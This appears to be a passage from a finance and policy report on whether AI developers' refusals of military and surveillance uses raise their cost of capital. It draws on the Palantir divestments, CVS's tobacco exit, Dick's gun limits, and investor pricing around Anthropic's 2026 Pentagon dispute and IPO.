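The clearest example of an AI company that investors excluded is Palantir, a US company that sells data analysis and AI software to armies, police forces and immigration authorities. Storebrand announced in October 2024 that it had sold its Palantir shares because Israel used the company's products in the occupied Palestinian territories. According to Storebrand, the products included a predictive policing system meant to identify people likely to commit attacks. Palantir had not answered Storebrand's letters since April.

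Storebrand's sale of its Palantir shares was far too small to affect the share price. It held about $24 million of the shares, out of some $91.5 billion under management (Spezzati and Fouche, *Thiel’s Palantir dumped by Norwegian investor over work for Israel*). The shares traded at a little over $40 at the time. On 5 November 2026 they were at $155.26, after a fall of nearly 7% that erased about $25 billion in a single day, roughly a thousand times the value of Storebrand's stake (24/7 Wall St., *Palantir (PLTR) Drops Nearly 7%, Erasing About $25 Billion in a Day*, 2026).

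More investors sold Palantir shares in 2026, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Investor pressure on Palantir builds in response to human rights and governance concerns*. The Belgian firms KBC and Degroof Petercam reportedly removed Palantir from their sustainable funds, and Argenta from all its funds. The Dutch pension fund ABP sold its shares in April. The investment manager Cardano sold 5.9 million shares in the first quarter, which was 89% of its holding and about 0.25% of the company. If selling 1% of a company lowers its share price by about 1%, Cardano's sale would have lowered Palantir's by about 0.25%. For the example company, a fall of that size would raise the required return by a little over 1 basis point.

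Sirois (2026), in *Palantir Shed Nearly 20% Over 12 Months*, reported that Palantir's shares lost nearly 20% over the 12 months to November 2026 despite strong earnings, while rival software companies kept their gains for the year. The known sales are too small to explain much of the fall. Palantir was one of the most expensive software companies relative to its profits, so a small cut in the growth investors expected could have lowered its share price that far.

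Palantir's shares fell 5.76% on 3 June 2026, when three shareholder proposals failed at its annual meeting, including one for a human rights assessment. An industry report attributed the fall to shareholders' concerns. But Palantir's founders control nearly half of the votes, so the result was unsurprising, and the figure is not adjusted for the market's movement that day. Norway's fund, which still owned Palantir shares, voted for two of the proposals. The temporary rules allowed it to vote but not to exclude the company.

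Palantir's reputation may have reduced its sales more than it raised its cost of capital. Some clients in New York reportedly decided not to renew their contracts in March 2026 because of the risk to their own reputations. The New York State pension fund warned that companies tied to immigration enforcement could face legal trouble and unstable revenue. Both problems would reduce expected income rather than raise the cost of capital.

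Palantir lost these shareholders while many European investors were becoming more willing to own arms makers. Storebrand objected to the surveillance of civilians under occupation, not to selling software to armies in general. Refusing mass surveillance may therefore please an AI developer's investors for longer than refusing weapons work does. But one company's experience is weak evidence, and nobody has shown that the exclusions changed Palantir's cost of capital.

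### The value of a temporary preference

Some investors might still accept a lower return from an AI developer because it refuses weapons work. But European investors changed their minds about arms makers within a few years, so investors may stop accepting that lower return while the developer still refuses the work.

This greatly reduces what their approval is worth. In an earlier example, some investors' preference for companies that refuse military work lowered those companies' required return by 10 basis points. That would raise the example company's value by 2% if it lasted forever, but by only about 0.4% if everyone expected it to end after five years. A refusal that permanently cost 1% of the company's cash flow would pay for itself only in the first case.

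If investors do not foresee the change in opinion, the share price rises by the full 2% and falls back later. A developer that sold most of its new shares before the fall would keep the benefit, at the expense of the investors who bought them. But it could not plan on this, because it would have to predict a change that its own investors had missed.

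## Companies that gave up a profitable line of business

Several companies have stopped selling a lawful product because they thought it was harmful. Their decisions are closer to an AI developer's use restrictions than anything in the research on sin stocks or weapons makers. If investors demand a higher return from a company that makes such a decision, its market value should fall by more than the lost income is worth.

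### CVS and tobacco

On 5 February 2014, CVS Caremark, the second-largest US drugstore chain, announced that its more than 7,600 stores would stop selling tobacco by October. Its *Form 8-K Project Better Health* (2014) put the cost at about $2 billion in sales and 17 cents of profit per share each year. Tobacco made up $1.5 billion of those sales, according to Chain Store Age, and other goods bought by tobacco customers made up the rest.

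Analysts had expected CVS to earn $4.47 per share in 2014, according to a Reuters report in Lincoln Daily News (2014), so the 17 cents was 3.8% of expected profit. The shares closed down 67 cents, or 1.0%, at $65.44 (Associated Press' *CVS and Level 3 are big market movers* (2014)).

The value of the tobacco profit depends on how fast it would have grown. Before the announcement, a CVS share cost $66.11, or 14.8 times expected profit per share. If tobacco profit had kept pace with the rest of the business, the $0.17 of tobacco profit per share would have been worth 14.8 × $0.17 = $2.51. But US cigarette sales had fallen by 31.3% in ten years, or about 3.7% a year. If CVS's tobacco profit had shrunk at that rate, and investors required a return of 10%, it would have been worth only $0.17 / (0.10 + 0.037) = $1.24 per share.

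CVS also said the same day that it had found ways to make up the lost profit, and it left its profit forecasts unchanged. The table shows how far the share price should have fallen if the required return stayed the same.

| What investors expected | Value lost per share | Fall in share price |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco profit would have grown with the business | $2.51 | 3.8% |
| Tobacco profit would have shrunk by 3.7% a year | $1.24 | 1.9% |
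| The same, but CVS replaces half of it | $0.62 | 0.9% |
| CVS replaces all of it | $0 | 0% |
| Actual fall | $0.67 | 1.0% |

CVS's market value therefore fell by less than the tobacco profit was worth. The fall is about what one would expect if investors thought the profit was shrinking and CVS would replace half of it. A higher required return is needed to explain any of the fall only if investors believed CVS would replace nearly all of the profit, and even then a rise of 7 basis points would account for the entire fall.

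Other companies' share prices also point to lost income. Gooding and Stephenson (2018), in *On business short-termism*, found that competing drugstores' share prices rose that day. Andersen and Bauhoff (2017), in *The Share Price Effect of CVS Health’s Announcement to Stop Selling Tobacco*, compared CVS with other large US companies and also found that CVS's share price fell in the short term while its close competitors' rose. They concluded that investors expected customers to take their business elsewhere. Share prices commonly move 1% on an ordinary day, so the comparison with the table is rough.

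A year later, CVS's share price had risen about twice as much as its competitors', according to Gooding and Stephenson. They took this as evidence that a company can accept a lower share price now in exchange for a higher one later. But CVS also had good news unrelated to tobacco. It reported a strong quarter within a week of the announcement (Frizell 2014, *CVS Reports Strong Quarter After Tobacco Ban Announcement*), and its business of managing drug benefits for employers was growing much faster than its shops. The decision lasted at least into 2016, when CVS began paying for a $50 million anti-smoking campaign (Fortune 2016).

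### Dick's Sporting Goods and guns

In February 2018, a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. Two weeks later Dick's Sporting Goods, the largest US sports retailer, said it would stop selling assault-style rifles and would sell no guns to anyone under 21. It had already removed the rifles from its main stores in 2012, so the rifle ban affected only the 35 stores in its Field & Stream chain. Wahba (2018), in *Dick’s Bold Move on Assault Rifles Is Also Good Business*, cited the brokerage Wedbush, which estimated that all hunting goods made up about 10% of sales and that the new rules would have at most a small effect.

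Dick's shares rose 1% that day while the wider market fell sharply (Winkler, *Gun Stance May Hurt Struggling Dick's Sporting Goods*, 2018). Its limits on gun sales then cost the company about $150 million in sales over the following year, or 1.7% of revenue (Bloomberg, *Restricting Gun Sales Cost Dick's $150 Million Last Year*, 2019). Some gun owners stopped shopping there, and the gun maker Mossberg refused to do business with Dick's. In a television interview, the chief executive, Ed Stack, later put the loss at "about a quarter of a billion" dollars (quoted in Washington Free Beacon, *Dick's CEO Says Anti-Gun Policy Shrank Company by a 'Quarter Billion Dollars'*).

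If profit fell in proportion to sales and stayed lower, losing $150 million in annual sales reduced the company's value by 1.7%. The reduction was probably larger, because a shop's rent does not fall when it loses customers. The share price did not fall on the day, so there is no sign that investors required a higher return. But they had little information and may have underestimated the loss.

Two weeks after the announcement, Dick's published disappointing results and its shares fell by as much as 7.3%. Winkler described the company as suffering from its gun policy. However, the results covered a quarter that ended on 3 February, before the policy began. Davies (2018), in *Dick's Sporting Goods Is Tumbling*, blamed competitors' price cuts and weak demand for goods such as basketball shoes. The company's cautious forecast for the rest of 2018 may have allowed for some lost gun sales, but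 the company gave no separate figure for them.

Dick's extended the policy. It replaced hunting goods with team sports goods in 10 stores as a trial. Sales in those stores jumped, so it did the same in 125 more. It also destroyed about $5 million worth of unsold rifles, which it could have returned to the manufacturers (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019).

### Facial recognition for the police

In June 2020, during protests over the police murder of George Floyd, three technology companies restricted facial recognition within four days. IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition software and said it opposed using the technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. Amazon banned police use of its software for one year (EPIC, *Tech Companies Pull Back on Face Surveillance*, 2020). Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police departments until the country had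 a national law "grounded in human rights" (Vanian, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition*, 2020).

Amazon and Microsoft placed use restrictions on their AI. IBM gave up a whole product, but a very small one. According to The Hustle's *Big Tech is social distancing from facial recognition, sort of*, the Associated Press judged IBM's exit "unlikely to affect its bottom line". IBM also still seemed to be supplying police departments with software that predicts crime.

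Share prices cannot show whether investors minded. Suppose Amazon gave up $100 million a year in sales, which is probably a large overestimate. That would have been less than 0.04% of its 2019 sales of about $280 billion. No event study could detect the effect of so small a loss on the share price, especially in the volatile markets of the pandemic. The three decisions show that a very large company can refuse one use of AI at almost no cost, but they are weak evidence about a developer for which the refused use is a large part of the market.

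Amazon extended its ban indefinitely in 2021, as Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union reported. Microsoft set no end date for its ban, but the ban was to end if Congress passed a suitable law.

### Withdrawals from South Africa and Russia

A few cases cannot show how investors usually react. The larger event studies cover companies that left a country rather than dropped a product, and their results conflict.

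Teoh and colleagues found little effect on the share prices of companies that left South Africa during apartheid. *Effect of Announcements of Withdrawal from South-Africa on Stockholder Wealth* (Meznar, Nigh and Kwok, 1994) found a significant fall, especially for companies that left early. *Disinvestment from South Africa* (Posnikoff, 1997) found a significant rise in the two or three days around the announcement. *Announcements of withdrawal from South Africa revisited* (Meznar, Nigh and Kwok, 1998) re-examined the conflicting results and concluded that timing was critical. Perhaps the companies that left early gave up income before there was much public pressure to escape. If so, the first AI developer to refuse a use may lose more than those that follow.

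Hundreds of companies left Russia or cut back their business there after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. A team at Yale graded their responses from A, for a complete exit, to F, for carrying on as before, and argued in *It Pays For Companies To Leave Russia* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022) that markets rewarded those that left. *Firms Entangled in Geopolitical Conflicts* (Tosun, Eshraghi and Vigne, 2024) used the same grades for 269 US companies but adjusted returns for risk. In the first five days after a company announced its decision, companies that left completely and companies that carried on as before both did worse than those in between. The 19 that carried on as before did worst, losing 3.1%. Over a year, companies that made a clean exit lost less than the others. The paper also cites a study by Glambosky and Peterburgsky in which companies that withdrew fully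 had the most negative returns.

Share-price reactions to companies' exits from Russia are hard to interpret, partly because investors had marked the companies down before they decided whether to leave. *Geopolitical Pressure, Consumer Demand, and Corporate Responses* (Kanchanasakdichai, Liaukonytė and Žaldokas, 2026) found that companies with heavy Russian exposure lost 2–3% more than others around the day Russia invaded Ukraine. When such a company later announced that it was leaving, its share price probably already reflected most of the lost income. *Divesting under Pressure* (Balyuk and Fedyk, 2023) found no adverse reaction to US companies' exit announcements. Their shares had been falling beforehand and stopped falling on the day of the announcement. Investors may have been relieved, or companies may have announced their exits once the worst news was out.

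Shareholders also reacted better to exit announcements that focused on products and markets, according to Astvansh, Eshghi and colleagues (2025). Mentioning employees, communities or the environment weakened this effect. Investors seem to have read the announcements mainly for news about income.

None of these studies separates a change in the required return from a change in expected income. But the price changes they report are mostly a few per cent or less, which lost business alone could explain.

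### What a refusal can earn back

A company that refuses some business may recover part of the lost income from customers who approve. For CVS, the most valuable of these customers were probably employers and insurers, not shoppers. CVS planned to use its quit-smoking programmes to help sell corporate contracts, and Wahba reports that giving up tobacco did help it win new contracts, although its shops lost many visitors. CVS's most loyal customers told Gallup they were more likely to shop there after the decision.

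Shoppers' promises may not predict their behavior. Many people promised to shop at Dick's in support, but they did not stay. "Love is fleeting. Hate is forever," Stack told Bloomberg. In a Stanford survey cited by Bloomberg, 69% of people could name a product they had stopped buying because of a chief executive's political stance, while only 21% could name one they had started buying.

Spending data from 2022 fit this pattern, though weakly. Kanchanasakdichai and colleagues tracked card payments at US shops, restaurants and hotels after the Yale team published its first list. Weekly spending at companies listed as remaining in Russia fell by about 12% compared with similar brands, while companies that had cut back saw no measurable gain. But only 10 companies were in the group that remained, the loss disappeared when every brand was weighted equally, and supermarket scanner data showed no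 boycott. If customers punish bad conduct more than they reward good conduct, a refusal mainly protects income that a company already has. A surge of new customers, such as the rise in Claude sign-ups in March 2026, is worth much only if they stay.

Staff may accept lower pay from an employer they approve of. *The Sustainability Wage Gap* (Krueger, Metzger and Wu) found that Swedish workers earned about 9% less in more environmentally sustainable sectors. *Social Stigma and Executive Compensation* (Novak and Bilinski, 2018) found that alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies paid their executives a premium. Workers in different industries differ in many ways, so neither study proves that ethics caused the difference in pay. Burbano (2016) avoided this problem by randomly choosing which workers in online job marketplaces learned about an employer's social responsibility. Those who did asked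 for less pay.

Even a small effect on pay can matter. Suppose the example company, with a cash flow of 10, spends 20 a year on staff. If its refusal lets it pay 1% less, it saves 0.2, which cancels a loss of 2% of its cash flow. It would also save 0.2 if two fewer of every hundred staff left each year and replacing each one cost half a year's pay. AI developers compete hard for a few researchers, some of whom have strong views on military work. Google gave up Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested. But the pay studies compare whole industries or employers' general reputations, and refusing a single contract is likely to have a smaller effect. Some staff may also want their employer to work with the armed forces.

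The evidence on legal risk is less direct. Research on sin stocks links higher returns to a greater risk of litigation, and Fard and colleagues found that banks charged more for loans in industries prone to environmental lawsuits. A company that stops selling a dangerous product avoids some future claims over it. If stopping removes a 1% yearly chance of a settlement that costs a full year's cash flow, it is worth 1% of cash flow. This mostly raises expected income, although lenders may charge less too. The gain could matter to a retailer such as Dick's, which had legally sold the Parkland gunman a shotgun a few months before the attack, though not the weapon he used. For CVS it was probably small, because American tobacco lawsuits mostly targeted manufacturers.

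### Companies refuse when it costs them little

These cases probably understate what it typically costs a company to refuse business, because companies choose which business to give up and when. CVS dropped tobacco, a shrinking product that brought in 1.6% of its revenue, according to PBS. Dick's restricted gun sales when its hunting sales had been falling by more than 10% for several quarters, and IBM had hardly any facial recognition business to lose. Companies with more to lose tend to keep the business. Walgreen and Rite Aid, CVS's smaller rivals, kept selling tobacco, perhaps because they could not absorb the loss as easily (The Washington Times, 2014).

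Balyuk and Fedyk found the same pattern in Russia, where US companies were more likely to stay if they had a larger share of their operations there. Among the consumer brands that Kanchanasakdichai and colleagues studied, companies with measurable Russian revenue or staff were more likely to leave than those without, but the companies without had little to withdraw.

McDaniel and Malone (2014), in *People over Profits*, interviewed the owners or managers of six grocery businesses in New York and Ohio that had given up tobacco. One three-store chain had once sold $20,000 worth of cigarettes a week, but was selling only $200–1,000 worth by the time it stopped. Two businesses lost considerable profit. An 83-store chain gave up about $1 million, and the owner of a delicatessen took what he called a $50,000 pay cut. Neither regretted the decision, but both businesses were privately owned and had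 no stock market investors to answer to. Three of the people interviewed were satisfied with the policy because it had cost them nothing, and McDaniel and Malone thought they could stop supporting it if it began to cost them money.

An AI developer that refuses military or surveillance work may be giving up a growing market rather than a shrinking one. Suppose the refused business would provide 0.2 of the 10 in cash flow (2%) that the example company, worth 200 at a required return of 10%, expects next year. If that business shrank by 3.7% a year, as cigarette sales did, it would be worth about 1.5, or 0.7% of the company's value. If it grew by 20% a year for ten years and then by 5% a year, it would be worth about 11, or 5.6%.

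The developer's share price could therefore fall much further than CVS's did, even if its refusal cost the same fraction of current profit and investors required no higher return. The developer would also forgo more profit each year, while CVS's losses shrank as Americans smoked less, so its managers and shareholders would have a growing reason to reconsider the refusal.

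## The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute and what investors paid

Nobody punished CVS for turning away tobacco customers, but when Anthropic refused the US military two uses of its Claude models in February 2026, the government tried to cut the company off from other customers too. Because Anthropic raised money shortly before the government acted and again in May and November, the dispute is the closest thing to a direct test of whether a use restriction raises an AI developer's cost of capital.

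### The refusal and the government's response

In July 2025, Anthropic signed a contract with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic and the Pentagon Need Real Alignment on AI* (2026). Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, put that amount at roughly 1% of the company's annual revenue. Anthropic relaxed some of its terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

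In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept such a term, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the account in a later court opinion. Amodei refused on 26 February.

The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk*. Within hours, OpenAI signed a deal to supply the Pentagon instead.

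The formal designation, which Hegseth signed on 3 March, was much narrower than his announcement. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the department's letter restricted customers only when they used Claude directly in defence contracts. On 6 March, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### The court cases

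Hegseth had relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in northern California ruled for Anthropic on all but one of its claims. She found the designation under the first law to be unconstitutional retaliation, based on an "empty invocation of national security". On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) compares the two rulings.

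The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers suppliers who might sabotage or "manipulate" government systems. Anthropic argued that Congress had aimed the law at hostile states and other bad actors. The majority held that only a supplier's actions matter, whatever its motive. Judge Henderson, who dissented, objected that any contractor willing to enforce limits the department found unreasonable would then count as a risk. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, shares her concern.

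If the majority in the ruling is right, an enforceable restriction on military use can be enough to justify a designation, even if the developer never criticises the government. Investors would then have to consider the possibility of designation for any AI developer that sells to the Pentagon with conditions attached, not just Anthropic.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

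### How losing one customer could cost many

The direct loss was small because government agencies provide less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). The danger was that the designation would drive away some of its business customers. Businesses provided about 80% of revenue in March, according to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026), and more than 500 customers paid at least $1 million a year, according to Augment's *Anthropic's $380B valuation has a new problem*.

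Defence contractors were the most exposed. The department's letter barred an aircraft maker from using Claude to write software for a fighter jet but allowed it to use Claude to run its payroll. Hegseth's announcement barred it from using Claude at all. A contractor unsure which version the government would enforce had good reason to be cautious. Suppose it earns a 10% profit on $1 billion a year of military sales and spends $1 million a year on Claude. A 1% chance of losing those sales costs it $1 million a year in expected profit, as much as it spends on Claude. Since other developers sell similar models, it may switch even if its lawyers think the government would lose in court. Some defence contractors dropped Anthropic's technology within days, as Booth reported.

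Companies with no military work could be wary too. Reuters reported that some investors feared Anthropic would lose potential customers who wanted to avoid becoming targets of the administration. Dan Ives, an analyst at the brokerage Wedbush, told Fortune (2026) that businesses would now put "pencils down" on projects with Anthropic.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that insiders expected Anthropic to lose tens of billions of dollars in direct and indirect contracts over the coming years if the designation stayed, at least a hundred times the value of the Pentagon contract. In a March court filing, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars. His estimate accounted for how likely each customer was to assume the broadest possible ban, so it was an expected loss of revenue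 rather than an increase in the cost of capital. Anthropic was suing to overturn the designation at the time, which gave him a reason to emphasise the harm.

The government could also have raised Anthropic's required return directly. Hegseth's announcement covered the military's suppliers and partners, including Amazon and Nvidia, which were also major investors in Anthropic. If the ban had applied to investments, some of the company's largest potential shareholders could not have bought its shares at any price, which raises the required return in Merton's model. As Axios pointed out, the ban might also have stopped Nvidia from selling Anthropic the chips it depends on, but the formal designation blocked neither the investments nor the chip sales.

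Retaliation also raises the required return if investors cannot diversify the risk away. Much of this risk seems diversifiable, because competitors often gained what Anthropic lost. OpenAI took over the classified work, and the State Department switched to OpenAI's models. An investor with shares in both companies therefore lost less than one who owned only Anthropic. Investors would find it harder to protect themselves against a government that turned against AI developers in general. After the export control on Anthropic's models in June, Linthicum told Fortune that OpenAI might also hesitate to release its next model.

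### What investors said and did

Mathews interviewed six of Anthropic's roughly 270 investors in early March, and they disagreed about the dispute. Jacques Tohme of the firm Amerocap did not support the company's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds was disappointed that the two sides had quarrelled in public, but he expected little damage because it was "really just one contract". Alberto Emprin of 3LB Seed Capital praised Amodei for his stand. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought the company would gain more from the publicity than it would lose from the lost contracts. One of the six had recently sold their shares, though not necessarily because of the dispute.

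The largest investors said little in public. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, declined to take Anthropic's side when the dispute came up in a meeting with Hegseth. Another investor feared that speaking up would make matters worse, and a third said Anthropic had asked them to stay quiet. Their silence is therefore weak evidence of what they thought of the refusal.

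Some investors privately tried to calm the dispute. The venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted Anthropic's executives, and other investors approached people they knew in the Trump administration, according to Reuters. They told Anthropic that they supported it but wanted a settlement. Some blamed Amodei for antagonising officials. Some also thought he could no longer give in without alienating employees and the customers who had come to Anthropic because of his stand.

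These investors were worried about sales, and none is on record as demanding a higher return. Only investors who refuse to buy at any price would raise Anthropic's cost of capital, and there are few known examples. In early 2026, the investment firm 1789 Capital, where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner, reportedly decided for ideological reasons not to buy Anthropic shares. At least one person declined to invest early on because it would have signalled approval of the company. Neither seems to have objected mainly to the two use restrictions.

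Many other investors were eager to buy. Javier Avalos, who runs the private-markets platform Caplight, told Fortune (2026) in September that Anthropic had for about a year been the most sought-after company in the secondary market, where existing shareholders of private companies sell their shares to other investors. That period included the whole dispute from the ultimatum onwards. The venture capital firm Point Nine bought shares in early 2026. Its reasons, given in *Why We Invested in Anthropic*, included the growth of Anthropic's annualised revenue from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and the number of software developers switching to Claude.

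### The prices investors paid

The table shows what investors thought Anthropic was worth before and after the government acted.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|
| February | Private funding round of $30 billion | $380 billion |
| 27 February to 6 March | Government ban and designation | |
| April | Offers in the secondary market | about $1 trillion |
| 28 May | Private funding round of $65 billion | $965 billion |
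| November | Public offering at $83 a share | about $1.5 trillion |
| 19 November | First day's closing price, just over $97 | about $1.75 trillion |

The February price is an imperfect baseline because investors may already have expected some trouble. Albergotti reported that Anthropic had been arguing with the Pentagon since at least early December. The later valuations also include the new money that investors put in. Without that $65 billion, Anthropic was worth $900 billion in May, about 2.4 times as much as in February. By then, the courts had made only provisional rulings. Judge Lin had temporarily blocked the designation under the first law in late March, and the appeals court had refused in April to suspend the one under the second law.

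In November, Anthropic went public at a share price above the $70–78 range it had first proposed. The offering raised $81.3 billion, passing SpaceX's June offering as the largest ever (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Trading opened at $111.50 a share, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The shares closed 17% above the offering price on a day when the main US indexes fell to seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

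A first-day rise is part of the cost of selling shares, because the sellers could have charged more. Anthropic and its selling shareholders sold about 980 million shares for about $14 less each than they traded for that afternoon, a difference of nearly $14 billion. Anthropic might have had to offer an unusually large discount if investors had been reluctant to own it, but the 17% rise was ordinary. The finance professor Jay Ritter has calculated an average first-day gain of about 19% for US offerings since 1980.

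The shares fell over the following days while the rest of the market rose. *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles* (Moadel, 2026) linked this to the company's unusual governance and the number of shares that could come onto the market. On 3 December the shares reached a record of $123.18, according to *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (EconoTimes, 2026). That figure is doubtful, because EconoTimes also reported a closing price for the day about three hours before the market closed.

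### Warnings in the prospectus

Anthropic told investors about the dispute in its prospectus, before they paid. It wrote that its public positions and its executives' statements had drawn criticism from "influential political figures". It warned of investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. It also listed a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, the possible return of export controls, and antitrust scrutiny of its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom. Anthropic said it expected to keep speaking out on AI policy.

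Nolan reported that Anthropic warned its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the court cases ended. Customers might also demand extra protection in their contracts, which would make each sale less profitable.

Such warnings are weak evidence of how likely the harm is. Companies list every risk they can think of, partly because shareholders may sue over one they left out. SpaceX also warned in its prospectus that worse relations with the US government could materially harm its business, according to Deccan Chronicle. But the warnings do show that investors who bought at $83 had a chance to take the dispute into account.

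It is also unclear what the government was punishing. Anthropic's warnings concern its opinions as much as its use restrictions, and Judge Lin's ruling treated the designation as retaliation for criticising the administration, according to The Information. Axios reported that Pentagon officials were angry that Amodei had published his objections and felt he could have walked away more quietly. Anthropic had also clashed with the administration over state AI laws since May 2025. A developer with better political connections that refused the same two uses without publicity might have lost only the contract. If so, attributing all the harm from the retaliation to the use restrictions would overstate the harm they caused.

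### What the prices reveal about the cost of capital

The dispute did not make financing prohibitively expensive for Anthropic. The company raised $65 billion within three months of the designation and joined in a record public offering six months later.

The figures in the table above cannot rule out a moderate effect. Suppose the dispute raised the required return by one percentage point. The example company, with a required return of 10% and growth of 5%, would fall in value from 200 to about 167. If Anthropic's shares were equally sensitive, Anthropic would have been worth $1.8 trillion in November without the dispute, instead of $1.5 trillion. No one knows what it would have been worth, so the table could miss a $300 billion penalty.

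Anthropic grew so fast that its share price would have risen even if investors had also begun to demand a much higher return. The company took in $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025, according to Stan. Its revenue rose about twelvefold in a year.

Comparing the company's value with its revenue does not solve the problem. Anthropic's value rose about eightfold between September 2025, when investors valued it at $183 billion, and November 2026. Revenue grew about twelvefold over a similar period, so value relative to revenue fell by roughly a third. In the constant-growth formula, that fall implies that the gap between required return and growth widened by nearly half, for example from 5% to 7.3%. Slower expected growth, rather than a higher required return, could account for the whole 2.3-point increase, since investors surely did not expect revenue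 to grow twelvefold again. A ratio based on profit does not help either, because Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, much of it from a one-off charge.

The high offering price also doesn't show that investors ignored the dispute. Anthropic and its banks chose the $70–78 range after the designation became public, so the range may have included a discount for it. The final price of $83 shows only that demand was stronger than they had expected.

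### Comparisons with OpenAI and SpaceX

One way to allow for general enthusiasm for AI is to compare Anthropic with OpenAI, a similar company that had no such dispute. OpenAI raised money at a valuation of $852 billion in early 2026, and its shares traded at a valuation of about $880 billion in April, only 3% higher, according to The Next Web (2026). By then, secondary buyers were offering to buy Anthropic shares at a valuation of around $1 trillion. On Hiive, a marketplace for private shares, Anthropic's share price rose 211% to about $900 in three months, while OpenAI's rose 8.5%, Particle News reported.

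Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in March, driven mainly by business customers and its coding product, according to The Next Web. That growth would explain most of the difference in what investors paid even without the Pentagon dispute, so the difference does not by itself show that Anthropic's refusal made it more attractive to investors.

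OpenAI is also a poor example of a company without restrictions. Reuters quoted Connie LaRossa, who works on national security policy there, as saying that its red lines "were the same as Anthropic's". Altman said that the Pentagon already reflected these principles in law and policy and that OpenAI had put them into its agreement. Anthropic wanted explicit exceptions of its own. The companies therefore differed more in who would decide what was allowed, and in how the government treated them, than in which uses they said they opposed. If anything, comparing them tests the effect of government retaliation rather than the effect of refusing certain uses.

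SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, is even less comparable. It went public five months before Anthropic, in a different market, and much of its value comes from rockets and satellites. Anthropic's larger offering doesn't show which company paid more for its capital, because the amount raised depends on how many shares a company chooses to sell. Altman told Semafor in November that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply, according to Stan. When demand is that strong, a few investors refusing to buy makes little difference to any seller.

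### Prices around the key dates

An event study would be more informative than comparing valuations months apart. Anthropic had no listed shares in February, so such a study would have to use secondary-market prices. Smalera's *What Anthropic's $350B round means for secondary pricing* (2026) puts these at about $300 a share in January, and they were about $900 in April. The designation did not cause a lasting collapse, but these prices are too far apart in time to show its effect.

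Even daily prices would be hard to interpret. A rise of 211% in three months averages about 1.8% per trading day. If the designation had lowered the price by 5%, growth at that rate would have offset the fall within three trading days.

Secondary prices are unreliable for other reasons too. Few shareholders wanted to sell, so many reported figures were offers rather than completed sales. Anthropic also announced that any sale its board had not approved was void, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026). Some buyers may have paid for shares they do not legally own, and a cautious buyer would have offered less for that reason alone. Five well-known companies also accounted for half the value traded on Hiive in the second quarter of 2026, according to PitchBook's *Q2 2026 US VC Secondary Market Watch* (2026). A shortage of shares in those companies could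 keep prices high even if some investors had been put off.

The appeals court's decision on a rehearing will be the first major ruling in the dispute since Anthropic's shares began trading. Prediction markets could help measure its effect. Suppose bettors put the chance of a rehearing at 70%, the court grants it, and the shares rise 0.6% more than the market's movement predicts. The decision raised the probability by only 30 percentage points, so the full difference between a rehearing and a refusal is worth 0.6% / 0.3 = 2% of the company's value. However, a 0.6% movement would be too small to distinguish from the shares' other price movements. On their first day, they traded between about $97 and $115, according to Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News*. Even a clear reaction could reflect a change in expected sales, in the return investors require, or in both.

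### Texas's punishment of banks

Economists have measured political retaliation more precisely in banking. In September 2021, Texas barred its state and local governments from many contracts with banks that boycotted fossil fuel companies or discriminated against the gun industry. Several large banks had limited their business with these industries, so the laws punished a self-imposed restriction much as the Pentagon did. Five of the largest underwriters of municipal bonds left the Texas market. (Underwriters buy new bonds from cities and school districts and resell them to investors.)

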